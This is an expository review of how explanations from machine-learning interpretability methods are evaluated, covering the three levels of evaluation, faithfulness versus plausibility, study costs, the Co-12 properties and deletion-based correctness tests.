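# Levels of Interpretability Evaluation: Proxy Metrics, Simplified Human Tasks and Real Applications

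## The three levels of interpretability evaluation

Interpretability research in machine learning aims to make the behaviour of trained models understandable to people. This is difficult largely because of the models' scale. According to *Explaining Explanations* (Gilpin, Bau and colleagues, 2018), ResNet, a popular image classifier, has about 50 million learned parameters and performs about ten billion arithmetic operations to classify a single picture. Anyone with the model can inspect all of these numbers and still have almost no idea why it labelled the picture "dog". Interpretability methods produce explanations, which are outputs intended to tell a person how a model works or why it gave a particular answer.

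*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) defines interpretability as a system's capacity to explain or show what it does "in understandable terms to a human". This definition raises the question of whether an evaluation must involve people and, if so, which people and what they should do. The paper divides the possible evaluations into three levels. Researchers can test an explanation with its intended users doing their real work, with people doing a simplified task, or without people, using a formula in place of human judgement. Later authors have proposed changes to the scheme, but the names of its three levels remain in common use.

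### What explanations look like

Feature attribution gives each input feature a number for its influence on the output. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced one such method, LIME, and illustrated it with a model that predicts flu. LIME shows the doctor a short list of symptoms, in which sneezing and headache count towards flu and the absence of fatigue counts against it. To get the numbers, LIME makes many copies of the input with some parts removed, records the model's prediction for each copy, and fits a weighted sum of the features to those predictions, prioritising the copies closest to the original. Each feature's weight in that sum is its number in the explanation.

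Explanations can also consist of similar examples. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) showed people a plate of food and a simulated AI's verdict on whether fat made up more than a certain share of its nutrients. One version of the explanation was four photographs of plates that the AI classed as similar. Viewers have to work out what the plates have in common, and this sometimes lets them spot a mistake. In one case, the photographs showed that the AI had mistaken churros with chocolate for sweet potato fries with barbecue sauce.

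Rules state a condition and a consequence. *Interpretability and Explainability* (Marcinkevičs and Vogt, 2020) describes a medical example, the falling rule list, which its designers used to estimate the risk that a breast mass is malignant. The doctor goes down the list and stops at the first rule that fits the patient. The estimated risk drops with each rule. A rule list can be the predictive model itself, or it can approximate a more complicated one.

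The remaining kind describes the inside of the network. Gilpin and colleagues compare it to examining a program's data structures, while feature attribution is more like following the program as it runs. In network dissection, one technique they review, researchers measure how well the activity of a single unit in an image network picks out the part of a picture that contains a labelled concept, such as an object, a texture or a colour. A unit that became active wherever a picture showed a wheel would be a wheel feature, even if nobody had trained the network to find wheels. Some concepts correspond to a combination of many units rather than a single one. Mechanistic interpretability, the study of a network's internal computations, works largely with features of this sort.

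### Why accuracy cannot serve as the test

The standard way to score a machine learning model is to count its correct predictions on data held back from training. This doesn't measure the quality of an explanation, because the model's accuracy is the same whether the explanation attached to it is careful or nonsensical.

Accuracy can also mislead about the model itself. Ribeiro and colleagues trained two classifiers to distinguish newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism. The first reached 94.0% accuracy on held-out posts. The second, trained after the researchers had removed many features that would not carry over to other texts, reached 88.6%. But on a new collection of websites about the same subjects, the first scored 57.3% and the second 69.0%. LIME's explanations showed that the first classifier relied on words such as "Posting", which occurred in 22% of the training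 examples, 99% of them in the atheism class. The held-out posts came from the same source and had the same quirk, so relying on it raised the classifier's accuracy on them.

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, by Caruana, Lou and colleagues, describes a mid-1990s project that trained models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. On one dataset, a neural network scored 0.86 on AUC, a measure of how well a model ranks patients by risk (1 is perfect, 0.5 is chance), while logistic regression, a much simpler method, scored 0.77. A third method, rule learning, produced the rule that patients with asthma have a lower risk of dying. The pattern was real because asthmatics with pneumonia usually went straight to intensive care, where treatment was so effective that they died less often than other patients, but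 a hospital that followed the rule would have sent them home.

The project dropped the neural network. Its members assumed that it had learned the asthma pattern too, and they knew ways to repair that fault, but they could not find out what other faults it contained. Caruana and colleagues suggest it might also have learned that pregnancy lowers risk. Logistic regression had learned the asthma pattern as well, but anyone could see the offending weight in that model and change it.

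### Incompleteness and uncertainty

Many systems need no explanation. Doshi-Velez and Kim mention ad servers, postal code sorting and aircraft collision avoidance, which all run without human intervention, either because mistakes have minor consequences or because people have studied and used the system long enough to trust it. They argue that explanation is needed when the formal statement of the problem is incomplete, meaning that something that matters to people is missing from what the model optimises and from what its testers measure.

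They distinguish incompleteness from uncertainty. An estimate of a missile's position may be imprecise, but engineers can quantify the imprecision and use it in their calculations. Incompleteness leaves a bias that nobody has quantified. The pneumonia records, for example, contained deaths after treatment, while the hospital wanted to know the danger before treatment. Data from more patients would have made the estimate more precise, but it would still have described the risk after treatment.

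Doshi-Velez and Kim list five situations of this type. A scientist wants knowledge from a model but cannot say in advance what would count as knowledge. An engineer cannot list every condition in which a complex system might fail. A lender wants fair decisions but has no definition of fairness that covers every case. A clinical system optimises cholesterol control but ignores whether patients will keep taking the drug. Two aims, such as privacy and prediction quality, conflict, and nobody knows the exact trade-off between them.

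In each of these cases, an explanation is supposed to reveal the gap. Whether it does has to be tested, and it depends on the reader as well as the method. The asthma rule alarmed people because they already knew that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. Someone without that knowledge would have accepted the rule as a finding. This is one reason it matters who takes part in an evaluation.

### The three levels, followed through one case

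Suppose a tool suggests diagnoses to doctors and gives reasons for them. Each level of evaluation tests in a different way whether those reasons are good.

Application-grounded evaluation tests a method with its intended users on the task it is meant to help with. Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend it whenever the researcher has a concrete application in mind, such as helping doctors make diagnoses. The method succeeds if it improves the result of that task, for example by helping users catch more errors, discover new facts or reduce discrimination. Doshi-Velez and Kim also cite a system that gives students homework hints, which its developers judged by the students' scores on a later test. Their baseline is how much an explanation written by a person would have helped. Experiments in which domain experts do a shortened or partial version of the task also belong to this level, and they are quicker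 to run and easier to find volunteers for.

*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment of that shortened type. In it, 101 American radiologists diagnosed 20 published cases in free text, each from a short description and at least one scan. One group worked without AI. The others received output from the language model GPT-4: a bare diagnosis, a ranked list of five candidates with brief justifications, or one diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Radiologists who saw the reasoning were more accurate than the unaided group by 12.2 percentage points and the bare-diagnosis group by 7.2 (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 14.2).

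Even here, the effect of the explanation is hard to isolate. GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step and in 75% when it gave only a diagnosis, so some of the gain may come from better advice. Step-by-step reasoning still had an advantage in a regression that controlled for whether the advice was correct. Spitzer and colleagues found no significant effect when they kept only the cases where the diagnosis and explanation were right in every format or wrong in every format, but this also removed the cases where the AI's help made the most difference. The cases also came from a journal's image quiz rather than from a working hospital.

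Human-grounded evaluation uses real people but gives them a simplified task meant to preserve the essence of the original. Lay people can usually take part, so studies can include more participants for less money. Doshi-Velez and Kim find it suitable when the target users are hard to recruit, or when the question is general, such as which explanations people understand best under severe time pressure. They suggest asking participants to pick the better of two explanations, to predict the model's output from an input and an explanation (forward simulation), or to say what would have to change for the model to give a different output, given the input, explanation and original output.

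*An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019), which Doshi-Velez and Kim co-authored, shows what such a simplification looks like for the diagnosis tool. The researchers told participants that a machine-learning system had worked out treatments for a group of aliens. Participants saw an alien's symptoms and a set of rules linking symptoms to classes of drugs, then predicted a suitable drug, checked one that the system recommended, or judged whether a changed symptom would alter the answer. The researchers wrote the rules by hand and invented drugs whose names began with the same letter as their class (the antibiotics included Aerove and Athoxin), so participants didn't need to know pharmacology. New concepts defined within the rules affected performance more than repeated terms did, and the pattern also held in a parallel experiment about alien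 recipes.

The experiment used aliens so that prior knowledge wouldn't blur the comparison between rule sets. But a doctor would use prior knowledge to catch something like the asthma rule. The experiment can show a designer how to write rules that people follow correctly, but not whether doctors would notice a bad rule.

Functionally grounded evaluation involves no people and uses a formal definition of interpretability, such as sparsity (how few features an explanation uses), as a proxy for the quality of the explanation. Doshi-Velez and Kim give two examples: improving the predictions of a type of model already shown to be interpretable in experiments, and showing that a new method produces sparser models than competing methods do. Both examples assume prior validation with human subjects. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider this level most appropriate when such validation exists, and possibly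 appropriate when a method is immature or when experiments on people would be unethical.

For the diagnosis tool, such a test might count the symptoms in each explanation, on the theory that shorter explanations are clearer. Or it might delete the symptoms that the explanation ranks highest and record whether the predicted diagnosis changes. Marcinkevičs and Vogt cite a test like this on images of handwritten digits. Ribeiro and colleagues trained simple classifiers of product reviews that could use at most ten features for any one review, so they knew which features were in use. They then tested whether LIME could recover those features, and it found more than 90% of them.

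### What the cheaper levels give up

The three levels require very different amounts of money and effort. Ribeiro and colleagues ran one of their tests, in which a program simulated the user, 800 times and averaged the results. Buçinca and colleagues recruited 200 people online for a simplified task of about seven minutes and paid them two dollars each, or 400 dollars in total before fees. Spitzer and colleagues needed 101 radiologists to work through 20 cases each. Less demanding tests are easier to repeat whenever the method changes, but more demanding ones measure something much closer to what the tool is for. Buçinca and colleagues noted in 2020 that researchers rarely ran the more demanding kind.

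Evaluations closer to real applications give less general results. The radiology result concerns one specialty, one language model and a handful of formats, whereas a finding about how people read rules might apply wherever rules appear. Doshi-Velez and Kim therefore want the claim to determine the level of evaluation, and they describe the levels as running from task-relevant to general. Relying on a simpler level requires evidence that its results carry over to the more realistic one. They listed this as an open problem in 2017, asking which proxy metrics suit which applications and which features of a real task a simplified one must keep.

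### Faithfulness and plausibility

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model does. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation looks to people, whether or not it is faithful. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) insist on keeping the two separate. They point out that people cannot judge faithfulness by looking at an explanation, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. This complicates any ranking of the levels.

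Better decisions do not show that an explanation is faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users come to trust the answers with sensible-looking highlights, and their decisions improve, although the highlights have nothing to do with how the model reached its answer. Such a system could pass an application-grounded test. Jacovi and Goldberg grant that it is useful, and it may be acceptable if users only want better decisions. It becomes dangerous when someone acts on the explanation itself, as in their example of a judge who reads a prediction of reoffending and takes the accompanying explanation for the model's real reasoning.

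But faithfulness alone is not enough. Gilpin and colleagues observe that a list of every parameter and operation in a network would be a complete explanation. For ResNet, that list would include the same 50 million numbers, too many for a person to follow.

### Two meanings of "proxy task"

Doshi-Velez and Kim use "proxy tasks" for evaluation without human participants. Buçinca and colleagues use the same phrase for tasks in which people predict an AI's decision from its explanation, and they place these near the human-grounded level. Gilpin and colleagues use "proxy model" for a simple model that imitates a complicated one, such as LIME's weighted sum. Calling automatic scores "proxy metrics" and human exercises "simplified tasks" avoids the confusion. When a paper reports that proxy tasks failed to predict real performance, readers can tell which kind failed by checking whether those tasks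 involved people.

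## Choosing the level of evaluation a claim needs

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) conclude that the type of evaluation should match the claim. They compare a mismatch to a paper on reliability that reports only accuracy. Researchers who claim that a method helps in a particular application should test it in that application, or at least run an experiment with people on a closely related task. Researchers who claim only to have found a better way of optimising a type of model, under a stated definition of interpretability, can use a functionally grounded test. For example, showing that one rule list is shorter than another does not require a study with doctors.

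Papers often leave the claim vague, which makes the rule hard to apply. Before choosing a test, it helps to write down four things: the claim in a falsifiable form, who will use the explanation, the decision or action it should change, and the consequences of believing the claim if it is wrong. The evaluator can then pick the least demanding level at which some result could refute the claim. The consequences matter most when the claim concerns an application, because the 2017 rule allows testing on either the real task or a closely related one. If a mistake would be serious, testing on the related task is only a first step.

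### Three claims and the tests that could refute them

Suppose a paper claims that its explanations are sparser than those of method X. The user is probably an engineer choosing between the two methods, and a wrong answer would do little harm beyond a poor choice of software. Counting the features in both sets of explanations, for the same model and inputs, could refute the claim, so a functionally grounded test is enough. The test also needs a second measure, because an explanation that lists no features would score best on the count alone. That measure could be how closely each explanation matches the model or, where the sparse object is itself the model, how well it predicts.

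Concluding that a model is easier to understand because it is sparser is a claim about people, which a sparsity count cannot refute. Speith and Langer (2023), in *A New Perspective on Evaluation Methods for Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, note that researchers have no agreed standard for how small a model should be, and that people sometimes understand a larger model better than a smaller one. Counts also can't be compared directly across types of explanation. Doshi-Velez and Kim ask how to compare a model that uses few features with one that uses few prototypes, which are typical example cases. A prototype can hold much more information than a feature, so five prototypes are not equivalent to five features.

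The second claim is that people can predict the model's output from its explanation. An automatic score can't refute this, since readers might do well with an explanation that scores badly. Testing the claim requires forward simulation, with a prediction counted as right whenever it matches the model's output, even if the model is wrong. It also requires a comparison group that sees the inputs without explanations, because people can often guess a model's output. If the group with explanations does no better, the claim fails. The claim must also specify which people it covers. Results from lay participants can refute a claim about lay readers, but if the claim is about loan officers, poor results from lay participants may only show that they didn't know the vocabulary.

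The third claim is that explanations help fraud analysts. Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022), in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design*, tested it with analysts who review purchases for a large online merchant. The merchant's model gives each transaction a risk score from 0 to 1000. Software approves most transactions below 500 and rejects those above 617, and people review the ones in between, along with some that other rules flag. An analyst can approve a transaction, decline it or escalate it to a senior colleague. The user and the decision are clear, and Amarasinghe and colleagues also priced the mistakes, valuing a missed fraud at three times the transaction's price and a blocked legitimate purchase at 0.8 times. An explanation could therefore make analysts right more often and still lose the merchant money, if it led them to miss a few expensive frauds.

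Forward simulation could not refute this claim. Amarasinghe and colleagues think it unlikely that the ability to predict a model's output is either necessary or sufficient for better decisions, and in this job the analyst already sees the model's score. The test has to compare analysts who review transactions with the score and an explanation to analysts who review them with only the score, because otherwise any improvement might come from the score. When Amarasinghe and colleagues ran that comparison, they found no evidence that three popular feature attribution methods added anything useful.

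### What each level costs

It is hard to tell which evaluation is cheapest because published studies rarely report comparable costs. The two online experiments by Buçinca and colleagues and the fraud study report enough for a rough comparison, though. In the first experiment, participants predicted how a simulated AI would judge plates of food. In the second, participants judged the food themselves, most with the AI's advice.

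The analysts spent about 45 hours deciding on transactions, less than the reported times suggest. Amarasinghe and colleagues tested seven versions of the review screen on 500 transactions each and reported mean decision times between 51.3 and 79.2 seconds, for a total of about 61 hours. But these times include a 600-second penalty for each escalated transaction, which represents a senior colleague's further enquiries. Analysts escalated about 98 of the 3,500 transactions, so the penalty added roughly 16 hours that nobody spent in the experiment.

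| Study | Participants | Average time each | Total time | Pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buçinca and colleagues, predicting the AI's verdict | 200 online workers | 7 minutes | 23 hours | 2 dollars each, 400 in all |
| Buçinca and colleagues, judging the food | 113 online workers | 10 minutes | 19 hours | 5 dollars each, 565 in all |
| Amarasinghe and colleagues, reviewing transactions | 3 fraud analysts | about 15 hours | 45 hours | staff of the partner organisation |

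The two online experiments together took 42 hours of participants' time, almost the same as the fraud study. Wages need not be an obstacle either, since the second online experiment paid the equivalent of 30 dollars an hour, and 45 hours at that rate would cost about 1,350 dollars, though professionals may well cost more.

The fraud study by Amarasinghe and colleagues was hard to run because it needed a merchant that would share its working model and records of 231,362 past transactions. The three analysts who took part were the partner organisation's entire fraud staff. With so few people, the researchers could assign transactions at random but not analysts, so they could not test whether explanations help beginners more than experienced reviewers. An online study can recruit more people if it needs them. Anyone choosing a level should therefore check early whether enough of the intended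 users exist and can spare the time, since a budget in hours or dollars may not reflect this constraint.

### Linking the levels with a matrix of tasks and methods

If results at a simpler level of evaluation reliably predicted results at a more demanding one, access to real applications would matter much less. Doshi-Velez and Kim want the levels to inform each other: the needs of real tasks should shape the simplified ones, and scores on proxy metrics should reflect performance in real settings. They ask which metrics suit which applications, what a simplified task must keep from the real one, and what researchers should consider when they characterise proxies for explanation quality. Researchers could start on the third question, which links experiments on people to automatic scores, without access to any real application.

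They propose finding the answers with a large table. Each row is a real task, each column is an interpretability method, and each entry records how well the method worked on the task. One entry might record how well a decision tree of depth less than four helped doctors identify pneumonia patients under 30 in the United States. Researchers would then apply matrix factorisation, which is also used to recommend films. They would fit a short list of numbers to each task (u₁, u₂, …) and another to each method (v₁, v₂, …), so that u₁v₁ + u₂v₂ + … comes close to each known entry. The same sum then predicts the unmeasured entries.

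The numbers have no meaning at first, and people would have to work out what they represent. Doshi-Velez and Kim suggest that tasks might differ in how much time the user has, how expert the user is, whether the user needs to understand one decision or the whole model, and what the formal statement of the problem leaves out. On this view, a nurse preventing an error at the bedside and a moderator checking a social media post have similar needs because both must judge a single case quickly, while a scientist studying a large genetic dataset may have days. They suggest that methods might differ in the units they use, how many there are, and whether they build new units out of simpler ones. Simplified tasks can isolate these factors one at a time, as the experiments with alien patients did when they varied the number of newly defined concepts.

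The fraud study used about 6.4 analyst hours for each version of the screen. At that rate, filling all 400 entries in a table of 20 tasks and 20 methods would take about 2,560 hours of expert work, before counting the groups who see no explanation. The entries would also need a common scale, since a doctor's accuracy and a merchant's losses are in different units. An entry can change with the design of the experiment. An earlier study with the same merchant and the same three analysts reported that explanations significantly improved accuracy, but Amarasinghe and colleagues did not find this gain under more realistic conditions. Factorisation would attribute such a difference to the task or the method.

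In *Explanation from Specification*, Naik and Turán (2020) described the table as still only a proposal. They suggested that the designer of a method could instead ask its users what would count as an explanation and build to that specification, rather than infer from hundreds of results what a task requires. A chemist, for instance, might ask for the part of a molecule that accounts for its classification. Naik and Turán expect this to work in forensic, medical and scientific settings, where users already have a rough idea of what they want, but don't claim that it works everywhere. Later authors have published similar-looking tables that list, for example, metrics and the properties they measure. Those tables don't record how well a method served a task, and it is unclear whether anyone has built one that does.

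### Later refinements of the scheme

Doshi-Velez and Kim's examples of application-grounded evaluation involve domain experts. But many systems have no expert users, and Buçinca and colleagues count a study as application-grounded if the system's intended users do the intended task. By this definition, their second food experiment, which cost 565 dollars, belongs to the top level. The definition is sensible, but whether a study meets it depends on how one describes the system. Online workers are plausible users of a nutrition app, but it is less clear that judging photographs for pay resembles choosing dinner.

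The 2017 scheme keeps experts at the top level even when they do only part of their task, but Buçinca and colleagues group experts who predict a model's output with lay people who do the same. Their distinction is more useful here because an expert who works through a shortened set of diagnoses is still diagnosing, while one who predicts a model's output is doing a different task.

Another weakness is that the levels do little to explain why a method failed. If analysts do no better with explanations, the explanations may have been inaccurate, or the analysts may not have understood them, or may have understood them but found nothing they could use. Speith and Langer therefore sort evaluations by the step they examine. An explainability method provides information, which should improve someone's understanding, which should in turn serve some further aim, such as fairness or better joint performance.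 Researchers can test the information by measuring faithfulness or by asking readers whether they find it satisfying. They can test understanding with questions about the system, and they can test whether the aim was met by measuring the outcome.

This sorting can be combined with the 2017 levels. Speith and Langer placed existing methods in a grid of three steps by two types of test, with and without people, and found examples for five of the six combinations. The missing one was an automatic test of whether an explanation achieves its final aim. They also point out that a good result at the last step can mislead, because trust may rise when an explanation makes an output look justified, even if people understand it no better. When a study of intended users shows an improvement, a separate test of understanding helps establish its cause.

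Functionally grounded metrics differ in how far they interfere with the model or its data. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2026), a review of automatic metrics, calls this dimension contextuality and divides it into five levels. Metrics at the first and least intrusive level use only the explanation and the input. Those at the second also use the model's outputs or internal activity, and those at the third change the input and observe the effect. Metrics at the fourth level alter the model itself, for example by retraining it, and those at the fifth need specially built data or models for which the right explanation is known.

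This fixes a practical problem in the original scheme, which puts all five groups under one heading. Dembinsky and colleagues explain that only the first three groups can assess an explanation where people are using it. The other two test a method under modified or artificial conditions. A hospital that wants to check the explanation for one patient's risk score can't learn much from a test that retrains the model, because the retrained model isn't the one that scored the patient. A research group comparing methods in general may find the same test useful.

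Stumpf, Teso and Daly report in *Explainability in Focus* on a 2025 seminar at Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science meetings, where participants refined the evaluation criteria. They label each criterion by its source, a model or a human, and by its type, objective or subjective. These labels separate a person's belief that they understand a system from their correct answers to questions about it, although a human-grounded study could report either. Participants also wanted researchers to check that an explanation is technically sound before testing it on users. This order saves users' time, provided that nobody treats technical soundness as evidence that the explanation will work for users.

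The criteria then depend on the use. For improving a model, the participants prioritised the model's performance after corrections, and asked for a comparison between experts who correct it with and without explanations. For auditing, they set aside joint performance and reliance, and chose the auditor's actual understanding, the explanation's faithfulness and stability, how many cases the explanations cover, and the auditor's self-reported trust. Trust is an odd criterion here, because an explanation that revealed discrimination should lower the auditor's trust.

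One of the seminar's worked cases, a system that screens job applicants, shows that a single tool may need different participants for different claims. The planners thought online participants could play the part of applicants but doubted that they could stand in for hiring managers. Their proposed study asks people to look at screens and complete a questionnaire. By the claim-matching rule, this study could refute the claim that applicants regard the system as fair, but not the claim that it is fair.

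Some authors have simplified the scheme. Dembinsky and colleagues call all evaluation with people "human-grounded", whether the people are lay or expert, and contrast it with evaluation without people. Speith and Langer mention two other schemes that make the same division. This division suits a review of automatic metrics, where the type of user study matters little. But it hides the differences between user studies that matter most for a claim about an application. For example, Buçinca and colleagues found that people preferred one type of explanation when predicting the AI's decision and another when making the decision. Readers who see "human-grounded" in a review should check who took part and what they did.

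### Whether the levels form a ranking

Application-grounded evidence is more realistic, but it is not always better. Critics object that studies of people reward simple explanations that match what people already expect, whether or not they are accurate. Dembinsky and colleagues warn that human evaluation is prone to confirmation bias, especially when a system's own developers do the judging. A person who sees a strange explanation also can't tell whether the explanation or the model is wrong. They may reject a sound model because its explanation was faulty, or accept a flawed model because its explanation looked right.

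The objection is strongest against studies that ask people for their opinion and weaker against studies that measure results. A fraud analyst whose decisions are scored against known outcomes doesn't get a better score for liking an explanation, and an explanation that merely confirms a wrong hunch will lead to a wrong decision. The objection still applies, though, because the random highlights that Jacovi and Goldberg imagine would pass such a study.

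Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, go further and argue that the whole sequence starts in the wrong place, because researchers invent a method and then look for uses without ever defining what a correct explanation would be. They illustrate the danger with features they call suppressors. Suppose a disease depends on blood pressure but not on age. Blood pressure normally changes with age, so a good model may use the patient's age to correct the blood pressure reading. Many feature attribution methods will then mark age as important, and a doctor may conclude that age affects the disease.

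An explanation can pass an automatic check and still mislead its readers. Suppose a model predicts y from two features: x₂, which is unrelated to y, and x₁ = y − x₂, a distorted measurement of y. The best possible model is x₁ + x₂, which equals y and gives both features the same weight. Anyone reading the weights would call the features equally important, although x₂ alone carries no information about y. Removing x₂ makes the model worse, so an explanation that ranks x₂ highly looks faithful under the usual automatic check.

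That explanation is right as a statement about the model, which does use x₂, and wrong only if someone reads it as a statement about the disease. This supports Haufe and colleagues' demand that researchers say precisely what a user may conclude from an explanation, as well as the reply that the levels are suited to different questions. An automatic test can show whether changing a feature changes the output, and artificial data with known causes can show whether a method picks out features related to the disease, but neither can show whether doctors make better decisions.

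Haufe and colleagues cite studies in which explanations did not improve the joint performance of people and AI as evidence that human biases get in the way of objective evaluation. A simpler reading is that, if the claim was that explanations improve decisions, the studies tested it and it failed, and users' biases are part of the conditions in which explanations have to work.

The levels form a ranking when the claim is that a method helps its users, and a well-designed study of those users then outweighs any number of automatic scores. The ranking doesn't hold for claims about faithfulness, which people cannot judge by looking. Dembinsky and colleagues similarly call evaluation with people the gold standard for testing whether explanations assist people, and want separate automatic tests of faithfulness.

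The call to formalise the problem first is compatible with this, and following it also requires people's input. Haufe and colleagues propose finding out what users need to know, turning those needs into formal requirements, and then designing and testing a method. They concede that nobody can formally prove that the requirements match what the users meant, and recommend seeking consensus among people from different professions. The fraud study similarly had to set the cost of each mistake partly by asking the analysts. They added that managers change the goal from one period to the next, and that reviewers may face different demands for speed on Black Friday than on an ordinary day.

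## Scoring explanations without people, one property at a time

A functionally grounded evaluation begins with a claim. The evaluator works out which properties an explanation needs for the claim to be true, chooses an automatic metric for each property, decides what to compare the scores with, and reports every score, including the bad ones. This method can cover far more explanations than a study with people. In *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022) relay the argument that small changes to a method's settings can generate thousands of different explanations, too many for participants to evaluate.

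In *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data*, Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues (2026) compared three feature attribution methods on 32 datasets. The methods were LIME, Kernel SHAP (which uses a rule from game theory to divide credit for a prediction among the features) and Feature Ablation (which removes or replaces one feature at a time and records how much the output changes). The researchers found six families of metrics in the literature and kept three: faithfulness, robustness (whether small changes in the input alter the explanation) and complexity (how widely an explanation spreads importance across features).

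They left out the other types of metric for different reasons. Localisation metrics check whether a heatmap highlights the right part of an image, which does not apply to tabular data. Axiomatic metrics test formal properties that often apply only to certain types of method. Randomisation metrics are most useful for deep neural networks, which the study did not include. The results also show why one dataset is not enough, since the quality of the explanations seemed to depend mainly on the dataset's complexity and the distribution of its features, and did not always follow the model's accuracy.

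### The twelve Co-12 properties

Nauta and colleagues compiled a longer list of properties of good explanations from the literature and used it to sort the tests in 361 papers published at twelve major computer science conferences between 2014 and 2020. They call the list Co-12 because all twelve names start with "Co". Six of the properties describe an explanation's content, three its presentation and three its relation to the user.

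| Group | Property | Meaning | Usual automatic test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content | Correctness | The explanation matches what the model does | Delete the features it ranks highest and measure how far the output falls |
| Content | Completeness | The explanation covers enough of the model's behaviour | Give the model only the features in the explanation and check that its decision stays the same |
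| Content | Consistency | Identical inputs get identical explanations | Compare the explanations of two models that always give the same outputs |
| Content | Continuity | Similar inputs get similar explanations | Add slight noise to an input and compare the two explanations |
| Content | Contrastivity | The explanation shows why this outcome occurred and not another | Compare the explanations for two different outcomes |
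| Content | Covariate complexity | The features in the explanation, and the ways they combine, are simple enough for people to understand | Measure how well each feature matches a labelled concept, such as a beak |
| Presentation | Compactness | The explanation is short | Count its features, rules or words |
| Presentation | Composition | The format and organisation make it clear | None in common use |
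| Presentation | Confidence | It includes a measure of certainty, and the measure is accurate | None in common use |
| User | Context | It suits the user's needs and expertise | None in common use |
| User | Coherence | It agrees with prior knowledge and beliefs | Measure its overlap with annotations made by people |
| User | Controllability | The user can correct it or interact with it | None in common use |

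Correctness is another name for faithfulness, and coherence is another name for plausibility. Completeness has two parts. Reasoning-completeness is how much of the model's internal workings the explanation describes, and researchers usually argue for it rather than measure it. Output-completeness is how much of the model's output the explanation accounts for, and the test in the table measures this part.

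The four properties without a common test can still be scored. Nauta and colleagues found two papers that measured confidence and two that measured controllability by checking whether explanations improved after user feedback. For context, some researchers estimate how hard it would be for a person to act on an explanation. Telling a rejected loan applicant to be younger gets an infinite difficulty score, and telling them to earn 5,000 more gets a lower score than telling them to earn 50,000 more. For composition, Nauta and colleagues found only tests of whether generated images or text resemble real ones.

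### How the tests for correctness work

Most tests of whether a feature attribution is correct involve deleting part of the input. In single deletion, the researcher removes one feature at a time, records the change in the output, and restores the feature before removing the next. If the explanation is correct, the features with the highest scores cause the largest changes. In incremental deletion, the researcher removes features cumulatively, starting with the highest-ranked, and plots the output as it falls. A good ranking produces a steep drop at the start.

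A photograph with grey squares over it may look like nothing in the training data, so the model's output may change because the picture is strange rather than because it has lost important information. Some researchers retrain the model on the altered pictures, but then they are testing the explanation against a new model. Others replace the squares with plausible content from an image generator. Deleting a feature may also leave the output unchanged if other features carry the same information, as Dembinsky and colleagues point out.

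Other tests don't involve deletion. In the model parameter randomisation check, the researcher scrambles the model's learned parameters and generates the explanation again. If the explanation looks the same, it can't have depended on what the model learned. Passing this check shows that the explanation is sensitive to the model, but doesn't prove that it is correct.

The white box check applies an explanation method to a model simple enough for its reasoning to be known. The controlled synthetic data check uses artificial data in which only one pattern can give the right answer. In one example that Nauta and colleagues cite, researchers generated pictures of flowers in which only the colour of one part distinguished the classes, then checked whether the explanations highlighted that part. The synthetic data check works only if the model has learned the intended pattern, so researchers should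 also report the model's accuracy, which ought to be almost perfect.

Nauta and colleagues use "fidelity" to mean agreement between the outputs of a model and those of an explanation that can itself make predictions, such as a decision tree trained to copy a neural network. They treat it as a test of output-completeness and object to papers that present it as a test of correctness, because two systems can give the same answers for different reasons. Other researchers have proved that for any classifier it is possible to construct another that gives the same output on all the data but has arbitrarily manipulated explanations.

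### A worked example

Suppose a model's output is 4a + 3b + 2c + d, and all four inputs equal 1, so the output is 10. One explanation lists only a, with its weight of 4, and accounts for 40% of the output. Another lists a, b and c with their weights and accounts for 90%. The first is better on compactness and the second on output-completeness. They tie on correctness, since every weight in both explanations matches the model.

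A more elaborate measure of size still doesn't capture how much of the output an explanation accounts for. Pereira and colleagues measured complexity with Shannon entropy, which is zero when one feature has all the importance and rises as the importance spreads out. The explanation with only feature a scores 0, and the one with three features scores about 1.06, out of a maximum of 1.39 for four features. The short explanation again gets the better score, but an explanation that listed only feature d would also score 0 while accounting for just 10% of the output.

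Combining the two properties into a single score does not settle which explanation is better either. Suppose the evaluator takes the percentage of the output that an explanation covers and subtracts a penalty for each feature. With a penalty of 20 points, the longer explanation scores higher, 30 to 20. With a penalty of 30 points, the shorter one scores higher, 10 to 0. The result depends on the penalty the evaluator chooses. Dembinsky and colleagues report several proposals for merging metrics into one score but no consensus on how to do it.

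How the explanation will be used can settle it. Suppose software approves every application with a score of at least 5, and an auditor wants to know which features were responsible for an approval. The one-feature explanation doesn't account for the decision, because the application scores 4 with a alone, which fails, and 6 without a, which still passes. The three-feature explanation does account for it, because a, b and c together score 9 and the remaining feature scores 1. A shorter explanation that neither method produced, a and b, also accounts for it, because the two score 7 together and the application scores 3 without them.

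An engineer who needs to estimate the score to within one point needs a, b and c. Someone who only wants to know the largest influence needs only a. No explanation is best for all of these people, so Nauta and colleagues recommend measuring as many properties as possible and presenting the results together, for instance in a radar chart with one axis per property.

### The VXAI review

The review by Dembinsky and colleagues, whose framework is called VXAI (for the evaluation of explainable AI), covers more recent work than Co-12. They considered 1,459 papers, assessed 866 in full and kept 362 that proposed a new metric or a new variant of one. They combined the more than 400 metrics in these papers into 41 groups. One group contains the tests that delete features in the order an explanation ranks them, and draws on 75 papers.

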